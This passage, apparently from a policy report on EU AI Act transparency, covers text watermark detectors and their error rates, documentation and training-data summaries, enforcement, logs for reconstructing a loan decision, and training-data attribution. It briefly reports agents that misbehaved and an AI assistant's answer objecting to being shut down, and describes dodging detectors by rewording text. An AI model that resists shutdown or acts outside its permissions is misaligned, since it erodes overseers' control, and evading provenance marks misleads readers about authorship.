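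Few people may use the providers' detectors. Anthropic's is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Its detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation. A newsroom might qualify, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), but its readers can't paste in a paragraph to check it themselves. Google's open-source software lets developers look for marks made with their own keys, which doesn't help anyone recognise text from Gemini.

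By contrast, anyone can use OpenAI's website to check an image or audio file for the company's marks, and Anthropic offers a free checker for signed files. But Indicator tried thirteen companies' detection tools for images and video in August and concluded that they needed improvement.

OpenAI says it restricts its text detector partly because the detector can miss watermarks and raise false alarms, and its own figures support this concern. When set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 per cent.

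Suppose a university checks 1,000 psychology essays, 100 of which ChatGPT wrote with a watermark. If students handed these in unchanged, the detector might find 95 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one accusation in twelve would be false. If the students first changed enough words that the detector found only 17 of the 100, it would still wrongly flag 9 others, and more than a third of the accusations would be false. A teacher who saw only "watermark found" could not tell which of these error rates applied.

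Secrecy also makes evasion harder. With a public detector, a student could keep changing words until the result turned negative.

The opposing argument is that the law has produced marks that the people it was meant to inform cannot read. Under what Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls "Machine-Only Transparency", a provider can comply fully while someone who receives generated content in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Goedecke had expected companies to offer free checks to everyone in the EU, but the code lets them restrict checks of free-form text to verified experts.

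Restricted access is reasonable while the error rates are this high, but a university may get access to Anthropic's detector when the student it accuses cannot run the test. The university should at least give her the result, the length of the passage and the detector's false-alarm rate, and look for other evidence before it punishes her.

### Does marking make the writing worse?

The main complaint about watermarking, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff makes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, is that a model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. In a contract or a medical leaflet, this would be a serious drawback.

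Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code has its threshold. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the complaint. Their position is plausible, because a reliable mark in a short text would have to force some word choices. In longer texts, the complaint applies to green-list watermarks much more than to the kind Anthropic uses, which leaves the average frequency of each word about the same.

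The experimental results are mostly consistent with the experts' views. Google's trial on Gemini users found no significant difference in ratings, and OpenAI has published benchmark results with and without its mark. Neither test would necessarily reveal a change in safety behaviour. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) cites researchers who say that watermarking can alter how a model behaves and make it less secure. Assessors can address this by running safety tests on the marked version that customers receive.

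A mark may harm a writer even if the wording is perfect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to tidy or translate a release drafted by a person. The translated release would carry the mark throughout. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame. This is exaggerated while few people can detect the mark, but it would be more apt if detectors were public and readers took "processed by Claude" to mean "written by Claude".

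The copyright research centre CREATe objects more broadly that such marks include both too much and too little. They cover a translated press release but miss a generated article that somebody has thoroughly rewritten. This is a good reason not to treat a mark as proof of authorship, but a weaker reason to have no marks at all, because much generated text probably circulates without anyone trying to disguise it.

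### What an assessor can score now

Anthropic and OpenAI now have a watermark and a detector, the two services that the 2024 traceability test required, so an assessor allowed to use their detectors could produce a real score. Under the 2024 rule, a watermark detected in 95 per cent of original texts and 17 per cent of reworded ones would score (0.95 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.56.

That number is only an illustration for OpenAI, because its published rates were measured on passages about particular subjects and on text with changed words, whereas the 2024 test used creative writing and a paraphrasing program. The old rule also gave zero to any detector that wrongly flagged more than 1 per cent of human texts, and OpenAI set its target at exactly 1 per cent. If the measured rate were 1.1 per cent, the score would fall from 0.56 to 0.

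An assessor without access can still score a provider's statements about which models and products it marks, in which countries, and whether customers have to turn the mark on. Statistical tests for traces of a watermark can help to check these claims. For ChatGPT, an assessor could compare answers from accounts inside and outside the EU. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because the existing tests are designed for known types of watermark and may not detect textGrain. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source and publish more technical detail, which should make such tests easier to design.

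OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the rival methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it published no figures for the comparison, so outsiders cannot check this claim. They also cannot determine how many API customers have switched the mark on, or whether every eligible user receives it. The assessment should record these points as "declared by the provider, not measured" and include the date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will update their documents.

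## Checking the documentation and the logs

An assessor may learn from a watermark detector which company's model wrote a refusal letter. But she needs documentation to find out what data the developer trained the model on, and logs to find out what the software gave the model on the day it rated the applicant "high risk". Documentation describes a model or system in general, while logs record individual events. A provider may keep good documentation but poor logs, or the reverse.

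### What the documentation must contain

The AI Act lists most of the required contents in three annexes and refers to a template for the public summary of training data.

| Document | Main contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV: file on a high-risk system | Purpose and version, design choices, models bought from others, origin and cleaning of training data, oversight measures, test reports, later changes, monitoring plan | Authorities, and the outside assessment body if there is one |
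| Annex XI: file on a general-purpose model | Architecture and size, training process, origin, amount and selection of data, computing power, energy use; for systemic-risk models, also evaluations and attack tests | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XII: information for companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, licence, architecture and size, input formats and maximum length, how to integrate the model, type and origin of data | Those companies |
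| Public training-data summary | Kinds of data sources, rough amounts, most-used websites, treatment of copyright opt-outs | Everyone |

Annex IV requires the responsible staff to date and sign the test reports, but a signature does not connect a score to the run that produced it, which was the problem at BNP Paribas. The annex also requires providers to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The file should therefore show whether a provider has done anything, for example, to stop loan officers from misreading "high risk".

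Model providers can cover Annexes XI and XII with a single form from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that is separate from the code on marking. The form specifies whether each item is for the AI Office, the national authorities, the companies that build on the model, or several of these. Authorities have to request their items, but the companies should get theirs without a specific request. Providers that sign this part of the code also promise to answer further questions from these companies within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release.

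In the loan example, the software company can therefore ask the model's developer for information. The bank only uses the finished system, so it cannot ask the developer, at least under these provisions. It has to rely on the instructions for use and its contract with the software company.

By contrast, the European Commission wants the public summary to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template's three sections cover the model and its provider, the data sources, and the processing of the data. Providers that continue training after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. As the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Just in time*, providers must publish the summary on their own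 website and wherever they distribute the model, no later than when the model goes on the EU market.

Much of the information in the published summaries is coarse. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from them, consists largely of size bands, cut-off dates and yes/no answers about types of source. One of the template's bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models can fall in the same band even if one was trained on thousands of times as much text as the other.

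The list of websites is more specific. Developers that collect data online must name the sites that supplied the most, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. The template defines these as the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. The list would probably include a newspaper with a large archive but not a biographer's ten-page website, even if the developer had copied every page of it.

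### How much providers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no criteria worth one point each. The criteria cover training data and other aspects of how the company built the model, as well as what the model is like and how people use it.

The thirteen companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40 points. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. Stanford HAI reports that the main gaps were in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

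The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the assessment changed each year. In 2023 the researchers scored what companies had already published. In 2024 they invited companies to submit reports, some of which contained previously unpublished information. For 2025 they revised the criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Some of the 18-point fall may therefore come from stricter criteria and the different set of companies.

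The index measures only public disclosure, so a low score is also not evidence of a breach. A company with 14 points might still have a complete Annex XI file ready for the AI Office. IBM's result weakens the claim that commercial developers cannot disclose much more, although IBM depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on selling the most capable model.

Developers were slow to publish the public summaries. Four months after the duty started, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data. A later article, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, still found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

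More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the researchers found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. They thought another 20 models should have had one, excluding older models with a 2027 deadline. The lab's project page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives a preliminary figure of 46 models without summaries. Because there is no central register, a summary counted as missing may have been published on a page the researchers overlooked.

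*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a framework for scoring such summaries and applies it to published examples. It reports that some were hard to access, vague or incomplete, which makes them less useful to copyright holders. Kieran Maynard observes that every provider ticks "publicly available datasets", so readers learn almost nothing from that answer. The answers about user data are more informative. OpenAI and Meta report training on it, while the developers of the open models Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 report that they did not.

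A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. The legal risks also differ, because publishing the data means distributing copies of every book and web page in it, along with any personal details they contain, whereas a file of weights is not a readable copy of the data. An assessor should therefore record "weights available" and "training data available" as separate findings. Olmo 3's weights and training data are both available, but most open-weight models are published without their training data.

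### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). National authorities supervise most systems that a company builds on someone else's model. In the loan example, the AI Office would therefore supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the software company.

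The European Commission had said it would first use informal "technical compliance dialogues", and expected to intensify them after August. It also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office then sent formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler infers that the AI Office now expects providers to have already drafted their documentation.

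Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. In the other, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, so some of them may have published a summary.

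If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and may fine the company if it ignores that too. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was answering a question about OpenAI's misbehaving agents, though, and a recall over a vague data summary seems unlikely.

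*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The publicly reported steps were still requests for information, not fines. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results. Their objection fits the documentation, since an Annex XI file is the developer's own account. Until the AI Office compares the file with the model or with internal records, an assessor should treat it as a declaration.

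### Reasons for withholding information

The law explicitly accepts trade secrecy, one of the reasons providers give for disclosing little. Recital 107, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* reproduces, asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The template therefore requires less information about licensed data, as Slaughter and May point out. A competitor could learn a lot from the exact data mixture and filtering rules but very little from a list of known failures or the date of the last update, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the list or the date.

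Security is a reason to limit who sees a document. Someone who knows that a developer regularly copies text from a particular website could plant misleading material there, and a detailed account of a model's safeguards would help people get around them. Neither risk is a good reason to withhold documents from the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential.

Fear of copyright suits is probably the main reason for vague summaries, but it is harder to accept. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes developers as increasingly reluctant to disclose their data, while copyright holders demand more transparency so that they can act. A precise list of sources can become evidence against the company that publishes it. The law is also unsettled. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that developers need permission to mine works whose owners have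 properly opted out, but that the Court of Justice still had to interpret the relevant exception in case C-250/25. A developer's lawyers may reasonably advise saying little until the court rules. Yet lawmakers created the summary partly so that copyright holders could find out whether they have a claim, and exempting developers who fear claims would defeat that purpose.

The software company in the loan example needs different information. If its customers are in Austria and the model's developer has tested the model mostly on American documents, the company needs to know that. It also needs to know how the model handles tables of figures, which errors the developer has seen, and how much notice it will get before an update. It doesn't need to know which books the model was trained on. Most of the conflict over training data therefore doesn't affect the information that companies building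 on a model need most, and a confidentiality agreement can cover the rest.

Buyers can start with simpler questions, such as which model a tool uses and whether the vendor can produce the developer's documentation for it. The consultant Carl Heaton suggests both in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (2026). He writes that a surprising number of vendors cannot answer the first because their tools switch to whichever model is cheapest that week. If the loan software worked like this, the software company could have complete documentation for five models and still not know which one had rated the applicant.

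### Reconstructing one loan refusal

Only a log can answer that. Article 12 doesn't list what a loan system's log must contain, so an assessor has to work out the contents from what somebody would need to reconstruct a single output.

Suppose the software rated the applicant "high risk" on 3 March and she complains in June. The software had sent the model her application, standing instructions that she never saw, and the bank's lending rules, which it had retrieved from a document store. The model had then made a tool call, a request to another program, to fetch her file from a credit agency.

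| What to record | Entry for 3 March | What the bank cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software versions | The exact dated version of each | Whether an update changed the rating |
| Full prompt | Standing instructions and application text | Whether the instructions told the model to be strict with, say, self-employed people |
| Retrieved documents | Lending rules, version 12 | Which debt limit applied that day |
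| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, and the random seed if there is one | How much chance was involved |
| Tool calls | Query to the credit agency and its reply | Whether the agency or the model made a mistake |
| Output | Rating and draft letter, before any editing | Which words came from the model |
| Human action | Officer's name, file open for 30 seconds, rating accepted | Whether anyone really reviewed the rating |

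Each entry also needs the time and a common request number. Otherwise the bank may have all seven items in seven databases and no way to tell which belong to the same request.

Retrieved documents are easy to forget because they aren't part of the model. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, recommend giving every version of the document store a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters a word. The software then logs this code and the retrieved passages with each request. If the bank replaced its lending rules on 1 April, staff can still show in June which version the model received in March, but only if somebody kept a copy, because the document can't be recreated from its hash.

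Sampling settings are equally easy to miss. Paul and Nandy examined a financial advice chatbot that ran at a temperature of 0.7 without logging this for each request. Two customers could have asked the same question and received contradictory advice, and nobody could have worked out why from the records. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, want evaluators to store the temperature, the seed and similar settings with test results so that others can reproduce the score.

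When the model is closed, the software company can record what it sent to the developer's API and what came back, but not whether the developer added its own instructions, filtered the answer or passed the request to a different model at a busy time. The written agreement that Article 25 will require from December 2027 would be a good place to specify which of these details the developer must supply.

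Even a complete log does not explain the rating. It shows that the applicant's postcode was in the prompt, but not whether the postcode affected the rating. An inspector can test this by taking the original input from the log, changing the postcode and running it again.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

An inspector who resubmits exactly the same input may still get a different rating, most obviously because the model's output depends on random draws. Software that runs its own copy of a model can repeat those draws if it has stored the seed, the number from which the computer derives its random choices. Many API customers cannot set a seed or cannot rely on it to repeat the draws.

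Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers can still vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models keep more digits, but rounding affects their billions of additions in the same way.

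The order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests. To save money, providers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the hardware divides up the sums. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token is then generated from a different text.

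Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in 2025. They sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A bank that uses another company's API can rely on exact reruns only if the provider has made a similar change and accepted the slower speed.

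Updates cause larger differences. A general model name in the software's settings may point to the developer's newest version, so the model can change without anyone at the bank changing the settings. Choosing a dated version prevents this until the developer retires that version, after which the bank can no longer rerun it.

All these effects compound in agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same way, a run of 200 steps has about a 13 per cent chance of repeating exactly. The agent's surroundings also change. A website it read in March may have new content in June, and it cannot unsend an email.

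The log therefore has to contain the output, because a rerun may not reproduce it. Reruns can still show how typical the output was. If 97 of 100 reruns produce "high risk", the rating was at least stable. If only 55 do, the applicant was refused on a rating that was close to random, which is a problem for the bank even though its log is flawless.

### Keeping logs without keeping too much

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. These rules start with the other high-risk duties in December 2027.

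Six months is a short time to keep logs of loan decisions. An applicant might learn a year after being refused that her credit file contained a wrong entry. By then, a company that had kept its logs only for the minimum period could show an authority how it designed the system, but not what the system did with her application.

Privacy is the obstacle to keeping full logs. A full prompt contains the applicant's income, debts and perhaps a remark about an illness, and the GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary and to delete it when they no longer need it. Until December 2027, the bank also can't rely on Article 12 of the AI Act to justify its log, so it needs another legal basis for keeping the data. Storage space is not a problem. If each request takes up 20 kilobytes, the 12,000 daily requests that Paul and Nandy's chatbot handled would fill about 44 gigabytes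 in six months, which fits on a cheap memory card.

The two demands are easier to reconcile if the bank splits the log into parts. It already has to keep the application in its loan records, so the log can point to that copy instead of duplicating it. Versions, settings and times contain little personal data, so the bank can keep them for years. It can store the rest separately, give only a few people access and delete it once the period for complaints has passed. The bank should not remove the names from the log and call it anonymous, because a €15,000 loan, a postcode and a job history may be enough to identify somebody.

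An assessor should also ask whether staff could have changed the log. One common protection is to store the hash of each entry in the next one. If someone then alters an entry for 3 March, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party.

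No recognised standard yet sets how detailed the documentation and logs must be. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Even if it is finished, providers that follow it can expect authorities to presume they comply only if the EU has listed a European version in its Official Journal, so an assessor must check for that listing. Paul and Nandy also mention ETSI TS 104 008, on continuous auditing of AI systems, but following it does not give providers that presumption, and it does not specify which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment. For now, the assessor has to state the level of detail she expected and explain why.

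### Automating the audit

Paul and Nandy tried to turn such expectations into software. They went through Articles 8 to 15 and asked whether engineers could implement each requirement as written for a system based on a language model. They identified seven gaps:

- The same input can produce different outputs, which undermines the usual way of managing test data.
- Companies that build on a model cannot document its original training data, only the data they add.
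- Prompts and document stores change constantly, but the law requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification".
- An agent can act before a person has time to intervene.
- "Appropriate" robustness has no obvious number when the possible answers are unlimited.
- Some abilities appear only after training, so nobody could have listed their risks beforehand.
- Bias can lie in the tone of an answer, where the usual fairness measures do not apply.

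They propose 43 pass/fail checks to address these gaps. Some run before the company releases a new version, others while the system is in use, and each produces a record linked to an article of the Act. Where the law sets no number, the company has to declare one and justify it. For robustness, the pass mark is either a minimum from published benchmarks or the level the company claimed in its documentation minus a declared tolerance, whichever is higher. If the minimum is 85 per cent, the claim 95 and the tolerance 5, the system has to pass 90 per cent of the tests. Because the tolerance is declared, an assessor can see it and judge whether it is too generous.

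The seven gaps leave out two subjects central to assessing traceability and interpretability: how detailed the logs of a system with varying outputs must be, and how to explain an output that depends partly on chance. Paul and Nandy leave both to future work. Seven of the 43 checks concern logs, but they test matters such as completeness, retention and protection against tampering.

To evaluate the software, they compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. Both audits found the same eight problems in the financial advice chatbot. The manual audit took 72 hours and the automated one took 18, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. On a second system, which wrote marketing texts, both audits found the same four problems, including a lack of machine-readable marking.

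Periodic audits can miss problems that arise between them. The chatbot's owner audited it every quarter and rebuilt its document store between audits. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. Nobody had changed the model's weights, so nothing prompted a new assessment. The automated check detected the first rebuild because the store's hash had changed.

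The agreement with the manual audit is encouraging, but the comparison covered only two systems and could not reveal problems that both methods missed. The paper also gives no figure for how much work it takes to connect the checks to a company's systems. Paul and Nandy classify three of the problems as violations that trigger penalties, but they wrote before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Two of the three, missing oversight and missing risk management, concern duties that now start in December 2027.

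The paper doesn't always follow its own rule of declaring every number. The chatbot's owner reviewed 50 of 12,000 answers a day, which the paper calls far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence, but it doesn't state how many would be enough. If 5 per cent of answers are bad, reviewing 59 would catch at least one with the same confidence, so 50 is nearly sufficient. Measuring the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points could take as many as 385. An assessor would judge the owner quite differently depending on which of these the law requires.

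The check on the developer's training-data summary has a similar weakness. It requires only that the summary exists and that a computer can read it. The chatbot's base model passed, but so could a summary with just "publicly available datasets" ticked and a size band of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. VERA, the BNP Paribas software, sends such questions to a named reviewer, who could use the scoring framework that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed.

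## Tracing an answer back to training data

Even a complete log does not show where a model learned what it wrote. When Darwin's biographer asks whether a sentence in the library chatbot's page came from her book, she could mean any of these questions:

- Does her book, or any other text in the training data, contain the same words?
- Did training on her book change the model so that it gave this answer?
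- Did the chatbot fetch her book, or a web page that quotes it, while it was answering?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Providers can use the word "source" for all of them, so an assessor should ask which one a provider means when it promises answers traceable to their sources.

### Finding the same words

Ai2's tool for its Olmo models looks for identical wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches the full training data of a model called OLMo 2 32B, which comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. They treated every token as the start of a passage and sorted all these passages in advance. Looking up a phrase then works like finding a name in a phone book. Each step halves the range, so about 40 steps are enough. For each answer, the tool does the following:

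1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to be coincidences. For this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest values. From an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch. If more than ten contain it, the tool picks ten at random.
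4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average and needed no specialised AI chips. An AI judge rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is correct. The model may have learned the phrase from another document that contains it, or put it together from several texts that don't contain it.

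A search for identical wording can also miss a real source if the model has paraphrased or translated it. Code has a similar problem when the names in it change, because every new name interrupts the match. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on fragments of more than 15 when the names had changed.

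### Estimating what a text changed

A training text's influence on an answer is how much the answer would change if the developer removed the text and retrained the model. Researchers usually measure this as the change in the answer's probability. By this definition, an influential text doesn't have to share any words with the answer, and even a text that contains the whole answer can have almost no influence.

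Nobody can directly measure how every training text affects a large model's answer. Doing so for OLMo 2 would take 3.2 billion training runs, one for each document. Even one comparison needs several runs, because developers start training from random weights and put the texts in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models.

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give this formula for the influence of a training text z:

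influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ (theta) is the list of the model's weights.
- f(θ) is the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the answer's probability.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the text z badly.
- ∇, the gradient, lists how much a quantity would change if each weight rose slightly. The raised T means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.
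- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all training texts rises as the weights move away from their final values. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The rightmost term, ∇L, shows which weights the text pushes on. H⁻¹ reduces that push where the rest of the training data holds the weights firmly in place, and ∇f converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the answer. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to lower the loss. With N training texts, removing z changes f by about −1/N times the influence of z.

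A model with a single weight shows how close this estimate can be. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of ten numbers, nine zeros and a 10, so the weight is 1. If the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and a number, H is 1 and the influence of the 10 on the weight is 9. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the weight by 9/10, or 0.9, while the true drop is 1.

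The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest possible loss, but developers normally stop earlier.

### When the closest match is not the most influential text

Suppose the chatbot's page contains the sentence "Darwin spent eight years on barnacles". The biographer's book has exactly this sentence, and forty websites quote it from her. The developer also trained the model on sample conversations, and one of them answers a question about Isaac Newton by mentioning his years of alchemy. Retraining might give results like these, which are invented for illustration:

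| Removed from the training data | Chance that the answer contains the sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The biographer's book | 19% |
| The conversation about Newton | 12% |
| The book and all forty websites | 1% |

The book matches the sentence perfectly, but the conversation about Newton is the most influential single text. The model learned from that conversation to bring up a scientist's less famous work, even though it doesn't mention Darwin or barnacles. Removing the book alone changes little because the websites still supply the sentence.

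OLMoTrace would find the sentence in 41 documents and show ten of them, so the book would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing. An influence score for the book would be low. Yet the websites took the sentence from the biographer, so the model learned it from her work. To measure her book's influence, an assessor would have to group all the copies and estimate the effect of removing them together.

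Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar divergence in a real model. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, then looked for the training passages behind 5,415 facts. BM25, which only compares words, ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of them. Their influence method, TrackStar, did so for 51.5 per cent.

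To test influence without retraining, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each of these top passages. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

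The extra step is computationally feasible, but it measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. For example, a model that was trained early on many sentences saying that Munich is in Germany learns little from another one.

### How accurate the estimates are

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, then applied them to models with up to 52 billion. One of their examples was an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the training texts ranked most influential merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the top-ranked text was a science-fiction passage in which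 a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

These results suggested that larger models draw on themes more than on wording. But instead of retraining models to check their estimates, Grosse and colleagues used a calculation that keeps the weights close to their trained values. A year later, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. One reason they gave is that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

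Since then, researchers have made more progress on reducing storage and computing time than on improving accuracy. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients that such methods store. For 1,000 questions about the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 7B, an earlier method needed 1,639 gibibytes of storage and 13 minutes. LoRIF nearly matched its quality using 81 gibibytes and 36 seconds. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier libraries.

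Li, Le and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimates on GPT-2 small, a model with only 124 million weights, using a training set of 1,024 examples. They removed 50 of the examples one at a time, retrained the model, and compared the actual effects with the estimated ones, which took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship, so the estimates account for only about a sixth of the variation in the ranks.

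Most researchers use a check that takes less computation, the linear datamodeling score. They retrain a small model on random subsets of the data, add up the influence scores of the texts in each subset, and test how well these sums predict how the retrained models' outputs rank. LoRIF scored 0.34 in under five minutes of query time, while the method from the 2023 study scored 0.39 but took 20 hours.

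Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated how much of the difference between runs is due to chance, which reduced the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five. The check is still limited to small models, and nobody has established how accurate influence scores are for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

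In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether high-scoring texts contain what the model learned. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. If only the model trained on the full data had learned the fact, the removed sentences should have ranked near the top for that fact. But at best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves.

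In the model they trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences named only one half of the fact. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This is partly an artefact of the scoring, which gives extra weight to very short texts, but it may also partly reflect real influence, since a model trained often on "Paris" becomes more likely to produce it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Influence scores can suggest where to look, but they are too unreliable a basis for deciding what a developer owes the biographer.

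### Whether a cited page supports the claim

Pages that a chatbot fetches from the web enter only the model's context, so testing what one of them contributed to an answer takes much less work than testing a training text. An assessor with access to the software can delete the page from the context, generate the answer several more times and see whether a particular claim disappears.

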